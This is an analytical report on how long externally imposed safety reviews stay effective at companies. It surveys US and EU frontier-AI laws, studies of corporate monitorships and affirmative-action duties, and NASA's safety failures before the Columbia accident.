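# Do externally imposed safety reviews last inside AI companies? How to design them and how to check them from outside

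## What an imposed safety review is and which ones bind AI companies

A safety review is imposed when a court order, a settlement, an agreement with a public authority or a statute requires a company to check the risks of a product or activity. American courts, prosecutors and regulators have long imposed such reviews on companies that broke the law. More recently, legislatures have begun to require something similar of developers of the most capable AI models, even if they have done nothing wrong.

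Suppose an authority orders a company to review every release for safety. In the first year, executives attend the meetings and the authority reads the reports closely. Five years later, the officials who negotiated the order have changed jobs, the public has forgotten the scandal behind it, and a competitor is about to release a similar product first. Whether the review still changes what the company releases depends partly on the legal instrument behind it, because instruments differ in who monitors the company and for how long.

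### The legal instruments

A consent decree is a settlement that the parties, often a government agency and a company, negotiate and a court then enters as its own order. A company that breaks the terms is therefore disobeying a court. Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, trace today's corporate monitors partly to decrees over schools, prisons and police departments. In those cases the court appointed an outsider, whose powers ranged from reporting to the court to deciding disputes.

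An agency can get much the same result without a judge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, issues consent orders itself once a company agrees to them. If the company later violates the order, the government sues for civil penalties. The FTC's orders against Facebook and Twitter took this form.

Criminal prosecutors can impose a review through two kinds of agreement. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but suspend them while the company meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges but can still do so later if the company breaks the terms. Either kind may require a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is keeping its side of the deal. The company hires and pays the monitor, who reports to the government, in most cases for 18 to 36 months according to Ford and Hess.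 By their count, the Department of Justice had imposed at least 44 monitorships by 2009, nearly all of them from 2003 or later. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, started earlier because it had very little authority to fine anyone before 1984 and relied on procedural reforms and outside monitors instead.

Corporate probation follows a conviction. The sentencing court can order the company to set up a compliance programme and report on it, and can tighten the conditions or resentence the company if it does not comply.

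State attorneys general also make their own agreements with companies, often in exchange for dropping a claim or an objection. One example is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, made when the company restructured. The consequences of a breach depend heavily on how the parties drafted the agreement.

Unlike all of these, a statute places a duty on every company that meets a definition, and nobody at the company signs it.

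| Instrument | Who imposes it | Who checks | What a breach costs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | A court, on terms the parties negotiated | The court and the plaintiff, often through a monitor | Contempt of court | On a set date, or when the court finds that the company has complied |
| Agency consent order | An agency such as the FTC | The agency, often through an outside assessor | Civil penalties for each violation | On a set date; for FTC orders, usually after 20 years |
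| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors, after filing charges | Prosecutors, sometimes through a monitor | Prosecution on the suspended charges | At the end of the term, when prosecutors drop the charges |
| Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors, without filing charges | Prosecutors, sometimes through a monitor | New charges | At the end of the term |
| Corporate probation | The sentencing court | The court, through a probation officer or an expert | Stricter conditions or a new sentence | At the end of the term, at most five years in federal cases |
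| Agreement with an attorney general | A state attorney general | The attorney general's office | A lawsuit over the agreement or the original claim | As the agreement provides |
| Statute | A legislature | An agency or attorney general, sometimes with an outside auditor | Usually civil penalties | On repeal or amendment, when a higher law displaces it, or when the company no longer meets the definition |

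A monitor appointed for the usual term in a criminal settlement would have left well before the fifth year in the example above. A statute would still be in force, but there might never have been anyone whose main job was to watch that one company.

### Duty, procedure and effect on decisions

A safety review can remain in place in at least three senses. The legal duty remains as long as some enforcer is entitled to act on a breach. The procedure remains as long as staff still hold the meetings and complete the documents. The effect on decisions remains only if the review still delays, changes or stops releases.

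The duty to carry out a review and the procedure for doing so can survive after the review has stopped having an effect. Imagine a company under an order that requires a written risk assessment before each launch. At first, the reviewers see each product three months ahead and send many back for changes. A few years later, they receive the assessment the day before launch. Every form is complete, but no launch has changed in two years. Such a review is hollow, and an inspector who checked only the files would find nothing wrong with it.

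A review can affect decisions without rejecting anything. If engineers drop a risky feature early because they expect the reviewers to object, the review is working. A low rejection rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a review has no effect. A review can also continue to affect decisions after the order requiring it has lapsed, if the company keeps it going.

An outsider can establish the legal duty by reading the order or statute. The review procedure leaves records, but the company holds most of them. The review's effect is hardest to establish because it depends on what the company would have done without the review.

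### The laws on frontier AI developers in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union now have laws that bear on how developers review their most advanced models. The laws differ most in whether they require the review itself, a published document about it, or an outside audit of it.

| Law | Timing | Review before release | Published framework | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
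| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | As the company's own framework provides | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As the company's own framework provides | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As the company's own framework provides | Yes | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
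| EU AI Act, for companies following the Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes | A summary, where needed to manage the risk | No, though outside testing of models is the norm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share most of their wording, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that together they amount to a national standard in practice. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The laws also define the risk narrowly, as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which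 a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. They don't cover harm to one user at a time, or any model below the compute threshold, however capable it is.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (enacted text in the law archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This is the law's term for a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do about them. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy".

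That creates an indirect duty to review. The Act does not prescribe who conducts the review or what it must contain, and the company does not have to hold a model back because of the findings unless its own framework requires it. The company writes the rules, and the state Attorney General can sue if the company breaks them. The company can also lawfully change the rules, even to weaken the review, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

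SB 53 does make some of the review visible. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier draft required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

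**New York.** The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause as California's SB 53 on reviewing assessments before deployment, and it also requires no audit. It requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from SB 53. The larger difference is in supervision. A dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the Act at the developers' expense. The office can write rules and consider further reporting duties, so the requirements could grow without a new statute. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, but the items the Act lists for it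 are names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which concern safety.

**Illinois.** The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the law's big step beyond those of the other two states. The filing duty and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028.

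Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

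Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. That seems right, but the auditor mostly verifies compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. An auditor could confirm that every promised review took place without learning whether any of them changed a release. The assessment of internal controls comes closer to showing this, because it must cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. An auditor who took "empowerment" seriously would have to look at decisions. Nobody will know how auditors interpret the term until the first reports, which cannot arrive before 2028.

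In the **European Union**, the review is a legal duty in its own right. Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024) requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

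Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts adherence as a way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security, and it does not list Meta. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 55.

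The safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable, with a safety margin. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. The three American statutes have no equivalent rule. A major limitation of the chapter is that the company sets and applies the criteria for "acceptable" itself.

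A signatory must give the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that the signatory is acting in good faith. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. At least every 12 months, the company must also assess whether it has followed its own framework and record any lapses. If it used no independent outside evaluator for a model, it must justify that. These evaluators test models, but the chapter calls for outside assurance of the company's procedures only "as appropriate".

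The Commission has been able to enforce all this since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) lists powers to demand information, access models, require safeguards, impose fines and order recalls, but describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A first fine of $1 million under the state laws would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for a bigger company. In Europe, staffing may limit enforcement more than the size of the fines does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's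 projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Companies caught in wrongdoing and companies bound in advance

Nearly all the evidence on how long imposed reviews last comes from companies that an authority had already caught in misconduct. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez points out in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that authorities impose monitors exactly when they do not trust a company to correct itself. The AI statutes instead bind companies in advance, based on their size and the computing power they use.

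It is hard to tell which way this biases the comparison. Companies with a record of misconduct may have worse habits than the average AI developer, so a review might last longer at the developer. But those companies were also under pressure from a scandal, often an on-site monitor, and sometimes pending criminal charges. A developer under SB 53 has none of that pressure. Also, a company caught at its worst moment will often improve somewhat even without a monitor, and a before-and-after comparison credits the monitor with that improvement.

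Violations of bribery or workplace safety law are also frequent enough for researchers to compare their numbers before, during and after a monitor's term. But the state AI laws aim to prevent disasters that should never happen even once, so several years without one would be very weak evidence that the reviews still work.

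## Estimating how long the effects of an imposed review last

A starting estimate is that an outside monitor cuts a company's recorded violations by about a fifth to a quarter while the monitor is there, and that most or all of that improvement disappears after the monitor leaves. These figures come from companies that settled with American federal prosecutors. Some other imposed duties have done better, including one where employers kept improving for years after it lapsed.

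### Companies with and without a monitor

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements reached between the Department of Justice and publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019, of which 59 required a monitor. Bribery of foreign officials was the most common offence. The average agreement ran for 30 months, and the median company paid $17 million. Four in five agreements required a new or improved compliance programme, so most of the companies without a monitor also had reforms to carry out.

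The researchers measured the outcome using Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First collects penalties from 47 federal agencies. They counted violations of every kind, not only repeats of the original offence. The companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019, of which 37 percent involved employment law and 25 percent environmental law.

Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers measured how violations changed at companies with a monitor, then subtracted the change over the same stages at companies whose agreements required no monitor. This removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, including the shock of being caught and the threat of prosecution. It therefore also removes much of the bias that arises because companies caught at their worst moment tend to improve anyway. The result is an estimate of what a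 monitor adds to an agreement, and it excludes the effect of the agreement itself.

While a monitor was on site, companies had 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than the comparison group, depending on which other terms of the agreement the researchers controlled for. After the monitor left, the researchers found no significant difference. Violations in the two groups had followed similar trends in the six years before the agreement, and the trends converged again after it ended.

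If a company would commit 10 violations a year without a monitor, it would commit 30 over a three-year term. A monitor that reduces violations by 18% to 25% would prevent 5.4 to 7.5 of them. If the same effect lasted ten years, it would prevent 18 to 25. A monitor whose effect ends when the monitor leaves would therefore prevent less than a third as many violations as one whose effect lasts ten years.

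The real companies had fewer violations than that, averaging 46 over twenty years, or a little over two a year. Gallo and colleagues estimate a reduction of 8 to 12 violations per company, but they apply the percentage reduction to all 46. Over the average monitor's term of 31 months, the reduction is between one and one and a half violations.

### How much of the effect really disappears

In the simplest version of the analysis, companies still had about 9 percent fewer violations than the comparison group after the monitor left, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published coefficient and its t-statistic, runs from about 26 percent fewer violations to 12 percent more. The data are therefore consistent with both a complete relapse and an effect that barely faded.

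This greatly affects the total number of violations prevented. For the company with 10 violations a year, a lasting reduction of 9 percent would prevent about six more violations in the seven years after the monitor leaves, roughly as many as the monitor prevented while on site. Based on the full interval estimate, there could be anywhere from 18 fewer violations to 8 more over those seven years. The study is fairly informative about the monitor's term but much less so about the years that follow.

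Another difficulty is that prosecutors impose monitors more often when the offence was severe. Companies in the highest tenth of settlement payments were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to get a monitor than those in the lowest tenth. Companies that reported the misconduct voluntarily were 18 to 22 points less likely to get one, and those with more independent directors were also less likely. Violations could therefore have returned partly because monitors went to the companies most likely to reoffend.

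Gallo and colleagues dealt with this by making the two groups more alike in three ways. In the first, they grouped companies by size, payment, independent directors, voluntary disclosure and required board changes, and compared companies within the same group. In the second, they weighted the comparison companies so that the averages and spread of such characteristics matched those of the monitored companies. In the third, they removed passages about the monitor from the agreements, compared the remaining wording, and paired companies that had promised similar reforms.

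| Comparison | Violations while the monitor was on site | Violations after the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% fewer | 3–10% fewer |
| Grouped by similar characteristics | 23–25% fewer | 10–14% fewer |
| Weighted to match on average | 25–32% fewer | From 9% fewer to 2% more |
| Paired by wording of the agreement | 18–19% fewer | 1–2% fewer |

The right-hand column converts the published coefficients into percentages, none of which is statistically significant. The conversions are approximate for companies with few violations. Still, every version shows a reduction during the term. The reduction after the term is always smaller, ranging from zero to about half as large.

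Matching can only remove measured differences. It can't account for things prosecutors may know but leave out of the agreement, such as that a company's management is unusually evasive. The researchers calculated that such hidden differences would have to influence the assignment of monitors at least twice as strongly as the measured ones to explain the whole effect during the term. They also point out that the use of monitors rose and fell with the political views of each administration, so some of the variation had little to do with the companies. Both points support the finding that monitors help while they are present, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about what happens later.

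### Violations that nobody recorded

The database includes only violations that an authority found and penalised. If regulators pay less attention to a company while a monitor is there, recorded violations will fall even if the company's behaviour stays the same, and they will rise again when regulators resume their usual scrutiny.

Gallo and colleagues checked this with inspection records from the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant drop in inspections during the monitor's term. This is only partly reassuring, because among companies that the agency inspected at least once in the period, the estimate was about 23 percent fewer inspections while the monitor was on site. That estimate is close to the size of the fall in violations, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the years after the monitor left, the estimate was still about 20 percent fewer inspections,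 but violations had risen again, which fewer inspections would not explain.

The check also covers only one agency. The researchers did not repeat it for workplace inspectors, although employment violations are the largest category. They did compare how often companies faced a parallel lawsuit or regulatory action over the original offence, and found no significant difference between companies with a monitor (92 percent) and those without (87 percent).

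Monitors can also make a company's record look worse by uncovering violations. At Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company under a 2005 agreement over securities fraud, the monitor uncovered unrelated antitrust violations and the chief executive lost his job. If monitors often expose violations that would have stayed hidden, behaviour improved more during their terms than the count shows, and worsened more afterwards. Penalties also come after a delay, so some of those recorded after a monitor leaves may be for conduct before the departure, which would make it harder to tell when behaviour changed.

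Under-recording is likely to be a bigger problem for an imposed safety review than it was here. Inspectors have looked for pollution and unpaid overtime for decades, but nobody outside an AI company routinely records each time a risk assessment should have delayed a launch and didn't.

### What changed inside the companies

A monitor is supposed to change how a company works so that it behaves better even without the monitor. To see whether this happened, Gallo and colleagues looked at the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investment analysts and have less chance to read from a script. They used a word-embedding model, which identifies words that occur in similar contexts, to build a dictionary of terms related to "ethics" and "compliance". Each company's yearly score depended on those terms' share of the conversation.

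During the monitor's term, scores at companies with monitors rose by 24 to 28 percent relative to the comparison group, or 0.26 to 0.31 points on a scale where the average score is about 1.1. After the monitor left, their scores were still 0.27 to 0.34 points higher. These later estimates are not statistically significant because they are less precise, but they don't show a fall, although the article reports that the improvement vanished.

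If the estimates are accurate, executives kept talking about compliance while violations gradually returned. That would be decoupling, in which a company keeps a formal commitment but its work stops following it. The estimates are too imprecise to establish this, but they are a good reason not to treat a company's statements about safety as evidence that its review still works.

The researchers also argue that monitors reduce violations mainly by changing these norms. The supporting estimate adds little to the case because it is significant only at the 10 percent level and is positive, which on its face would mean more violations.

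The rise in scores tended to be more lasting when the monitor had done the job before or served a longer term. The estimates are large. An extra year on site corresponds to a score about half a point higher after the monitor leaves. But the sample is small, since the researchers identified only 57 monitors, about 14 of whom had previous experience. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the researchers tested roughly a dozen characteristics, so one or two would be likely to pass that threshold by chance. Neither experience nor a longer term predicted fewer violations, although the test had little power to detect a link. A designer of a review might reasonably prefer an experienced examiner and a longer term, but shouldn't count on either to make the effects last.

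After their monitors left, companies applied for about 43 percent fewer patents than the comparison group. The article gives this as 43 fewer patents, but the coefficient is for the logarithm of the patent count. The stock market value of the companies' new patents was 56 percent lower. Research spending had already dipped during the monitor's term. All three estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, so the size of the declines is very uncertain.

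Gallo and colleagues suggest that companies became more cautious and chose less risky projects. They say this may help explain why managers later abandon their commitment to compliance, as may the direct cost, which they estimate at $30 million to $50 million for an average monitorship. If they are right, a review that slows product development gives managers a motive to weaken it as soon as they can. At an AI company, the same caution might be part of what the authority wanted. Counting patents doesn't show whether the projects a company dropped were dangerous or useful.

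### Requirements that seem to outlast the agreement

The same data contain a more hopeful result, unrelated to monitors. Agreements require different reforms, and for each reform the researchers estimated how violations changed at companies required to make it, compared with companies that were not.

| What the agreement required | Violations during the agreement | Violations after it ended |
|---|---|---|
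| Changes to accounting or internal controls | 26% fewer | 26% fewer |
| Changes to the board, such as new committees or independent directors | 19% fewer | 15% fewer |
| A new or improved compliance programme | 24% fewer | 18% fewer, not significant |
| Closer monitoring by the board | 23% fewer | 13% fewer, not significant |

The first two requirements change the company's structure, and a new committee or control stays in place until someone abolishes it. The last requirement is for existing directors to pay more attention, which they can stop doing without telling anyone. Gallo and colleagues found that the effects of the accounting and board changes persisted, and that having a monitor did not make them last longer.

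However, prosecutors chose these requirements case by case, so the companies may have differed from the start. Between the end of the offence and the signing of the agreement, those with accounting requirements already had about 19 percent fewer violations relative to the others, a difference the requirements can't have caused. The gaps between the rows are also small compared with the uncertainty in each. The table isn't enough to conclude that compliance programmes fade and internal controls don't, though that pattern does fit what happened to some imposed duties outside criminal law.

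### Reoffending after other settlements

The answer also depends on which kind of misconduct one counts. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared two ways prosecutors settled cases with American public companies between 2003 and 2018. Some companies pleaded guilty and were convicted, while others signed a deferred or non-prosecution agreement that usually required specified reforms.

Companies that signed agreements were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission afterwards. Shirley found no similar improvement after guilty pleas, and thinks the required reforms plausibly explain the difference. But companies with agreements were more likely than those with guilty pleas to break federal, state and local regulations later. Among companies prosecuted for financial crimes, those that pleaded guilty were more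 likely to report weaknesses in their internal controls.

One explanation is that companies repaired what prosecutors were watching and neglected the rest. Another is selection, since prosecutors decide which companies get an agreement and which have to plead guilty. Either way, a company under an imposed review could get better at managing the risk named in the order while its record on other risks gets worse. An evaluator who tracked only the named risk would then call the review a success.

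Shirley regards the rise in regulatory violations as confirming the relapse that Gallo and colleagues found. It does so only partly, because the comparison is with guilty pleas and does not isolate what happens when a monitor leaves. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in February 2026, Root Martinez still described the empirical research on monitorships as limited and concluded that their effects often fade, which seems about right.

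### What happened when courts let go

School desegregation orders also show what can happen after courts withdraw a duty they imposed. For decades, federal courts required many American school districts to follow desegregation plans. After three Supreme Court decisions changed the law in the early 1990s, lower courts released many of those districts. *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz, 2005) found that release led to a gradual, moderate increase in racial segregation.

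So the districts' gains shrank slowly. Anyone who had checked one year after release might have concluded that the gains were permanent. A school district must assign pupils again every year, and new families keep moving in, so a plan that nobody maintains will lose its effect even if no official tries to reverse it.

The pattern was different in police hiring, where federal courts imposed racial quotas on many departments in the 1970s. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) summarises a 2012 paper by Miller and Segal, which found that the quotas significantly increased the share of Black officers relative to national trends. After the courts ended the quotas, that share stopped growing, but the departments kept the gains they had already made.

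The levelling-off is a weaker form of persistence than it looks, because officers hired under a quota can stay for decades. A department's makeup would therefore hold steady for years even if it went straight back to its old hiring practices. The levelling-off suggests that the quotas changed the workforce more than they changed recruiting.

### A duty whose effect kept growing

The most favourable evidence comes from Miller's 2017 study of employers with federal contracts. Under Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, larger contractors had to make a good-faith effort to employ minority workers in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. They also had to write a plan for each workplace that identified shortfalls and set goals and timetables, and update it every year. These duties applied only while a company was a contractor. Companies often won or lost contracts, so the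 duties started and stopped at different workplaces in different years.

Miller used this turnover in an event study of data from 1978 to 2004, tracking workplaces by the number of years since the duty began or ended. Five years after a workplace first came under the duty, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the five years after it was last recorded as a contractor, the share rose by another 0.8 points. The effect was still visible more than a decade after the duty ended.

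Miller found little sign that former contractors maintained their gains because they wanted another contract. They were about as likely to win a future contract as workplaces that had never had one, and the gains lasted just as well at companies that never won another contract as at those that did. Employees staying in their jobs can't alone explain the result either, because that could preserve an earlier gain, as in the police departments, but could not make the share keep rising.

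The proposed explanation is that employers invest in what Miller calls screening capital, meaning anything that makes them better at judging applicants. A company might train recruitment specialists, develop job tests or build relationships with schools and employment agencies. Much of the expense is upfront, so once a company has a better way of finding good candidates, keeping it is more profitable than dropping it, whether or not the government still monitors the company.

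The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. According to a summary by Carmody for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Miller found that large employers, which tend to spend more time on screening and use more screening methods, also had a higher share of Black employees. But large employers differ from small ones in many other ways. Miller also could not rule out that managers had revised mistaken beliefs about Black workers, or that a more diverse workforce attracted more diverse applicants. Under each of these explanations, the duty changed something that the company then had no reason to reverse.

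Inspection was light throughout, and in 2004 officials reviewed only about 1 percent of the workplaces covered. A monitor under a criminal settlement watches one company closely for two or three years, yet the improvement still seems to fade. Close supervision therefore does not make an effect last, although it may produce one.

### Two results that limit the optimism

Researchers disagree about whether the contractor duty worked at all. An earlier study, Kurtulus (2016), used some of the same data and found an immediate gain of less than 0.1 percentage points, which disappeared within four years of a company becoming a contractor. Miller attributes the difference in results to Kurtulus's comparison group of non-contractors, some of which had previously been contractors. If the duty had permanently changed those companies, using them as the baseline would hide its effect.

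Anyone who studies imposed reviews at AI companies faces the same problem. If an evaluator finds that a company under an order behaves like one whose order has expired, the orders may have had no effect, or the effect may have lasted after the order expired. A company that has never been under an order makes a better comparison, but few leading AI developers will still fit that description now that statutes cover all the large ones.

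More recent data on contractors are less encouraging. The Census Bureau working paper *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* applied an event study based on Miller's to the years 2000 to 2014. It found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group, and a duty that changes nothing while it is in force has no effect that could last after it ends.

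Miller's data end in 2004, so both results can be right for their own periods. If so, the duty once changed behaviour at newly covered companies but had stopped doing so by the 2000s, even though the order remained in force and companies still owed the government annual plans. That would be close to a hollow review across a whole economy. It also suggests that a duty's end date, a design choice discussed in a later section, may matter less than whether the duty still changes behaviour by then.

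### Why some effects last

None of these studies tested why some imposed duties have lasting effects and others don't, so what follows is inference from a few cases that differ in many ways.

The lasting gains seem to come from things that a company keeps by default when the pressure stops, such as its existing employees or a job test already in use. The gains that faded depended on people repeatedly making the right choice, such as following the rules in every transaction or assigning pupils each year with integration in mind.

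Cost also matters, because a company has more reason to keep a change that makes it money than one that slows it down. If Miller is right, employers kept better screening because it paid for itself. The monitored companies may have had the opposite experience, with high fees, less research and fewer patents.

Some parts of a safety review at an AI company are more likely to last than others. Suppose an order leads a developer to build automated tests for dangerous capabilities and run them on every new model. The tests are likely to stay because they already exist, engineers know how to use them, and they may also catch faults that would embarrass the company. But someone has to decide each time whether to delay a profitable release because of a bad result, against commercial pressure and at an immediate cost to the company. It is quite possible that the tests will survive while the company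 becomes less willing to act on them.

Even the tests will become outdated faster than an employer's recruitment methods. A job test can remain useful for many years, but a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may be too easy for the next generation of models, and reviewers will then learn almost nothing from it. Keeping it useful takes new work each year, so it is more like the school assignment plans than the hiring tests.

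For these reasons, the prosecutors' cases are a better starting point for AI than the contractors' case. If an outside examiner improves decisions while present, a reasonable first guess is that between none and half of the improvement will remain a few years after the examiner leaves. The guess should be higher if the order makes the company build things it will want to keep for its own reasons, and lower if the order mostly requires senior people to pay attention.

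## Finding the points at which a review loses its effect

Averages over many companies can show that the effect of reviews weakened, but not what went wrong inside any one company. Finding that out requires following a single review from the event that triggers it to the decision it should influence.

When an order requires an AI developer to assess the risks of each release, a failure at any of several steps can make the review ineffective. First, someone has to decide whether a planned launch counts as a release. If product managers make that call, they can label a new model an update and skip the review. If the review goes ahead, the product team submits a description of the model, and the reviewers know only what it contains unless they can run tests themselves. They also need time, and they have little if the company has already announced a launch date. A reviewer who finds a problem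 must be able to raise it with whoever decides on the launch, who may be the executive with the most to gain from it. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the company kept its promises.

### NASA's safety organisation after Challenger

Investigators documented this kind of failure in unusual detail at NASA. Congress, a presidential commission and the government's auditors each pressed the agency to make its safety staff more independent. NASA is a government agency, though, not a company, and no court was enforcing an order against it.

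After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, Congress required NASA to create separate safety offices, but these offices got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that the officials who approved the launch had not known about serious problems with the booster rockets. It described NASA's safety system as "silent", partly because safety staff took no part in critical discussions.

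The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's chief, the Administrator. The office would have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw (recommendation reprinted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I*, 2003).

NASA created the office within weeks, in July 1986, and its head soon began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and missing spare parts. But the head never received direct authority over safety across the agency. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director, and the centres and programmes still funded the safety work. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. NASA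 had not centralised the funding by 2003.

The shuttle budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over about a decade. Starting in 1996, NASA handed much of the shuttle work, including safety tasks, to a single contractor and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. In November 1996, an outside panel that Congress had set up in 1967 found that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk.

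In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and struck the wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return and killed the crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how the danger from foam had passed through one review after another.

Two flights before Columbia's, foam hit a booster rocket. At the review before the next flight, managers repeated old assessments of foam loss, and nobody challenged the weak case for flying. The review before Columbia's flight didn't discuss the foam strike at all. The chair of the mission's management team called the earlier reasoning "lousy" in an email, but only after foam had struck Columbia.

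The people who should have questioned that reasoning were badly placed to do so. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. The pre-launch safety assessment that the chief ran for headquarters included the chief's own work. The shuttle programme's manager had only one safety employee. Programmes bought further safety services from the centres, so their budgets limited how much scrutiny they received.

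The records were also poor. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Its problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had formally declared anomalies, which hid how common foam strikes were.

During Columbia's flight, engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the shuttle, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris in the model's test data. An even higher estimate, 640 times, appeared at the bottom of a slide.

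Their briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts to fit the schedule. At the management team's meeting it became a three-minute item. People at these meetings felt pressure to keep quiet unless the discussion reached their own specialism, and emails from worried engineers never reached the management team. Safety staff provided no additional check on the analysis. Managers already saw foam as a maintenance issue, and the meetings did not change their view.

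The board worked backwards from a disaster, which makes missed warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, and the board acknowledged that the programme dealt aggressively with most threats. Its findings are therefore better evidence of how the review failed on one flight than of how often it failed.

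One explanation for the managers' attitude to foam is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. When an anomaly recurs without causing a disaster, people gradually come to treat it as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) traces the idea through both accidents, but notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing them. The chapter is therefore not an independent test of her theory.

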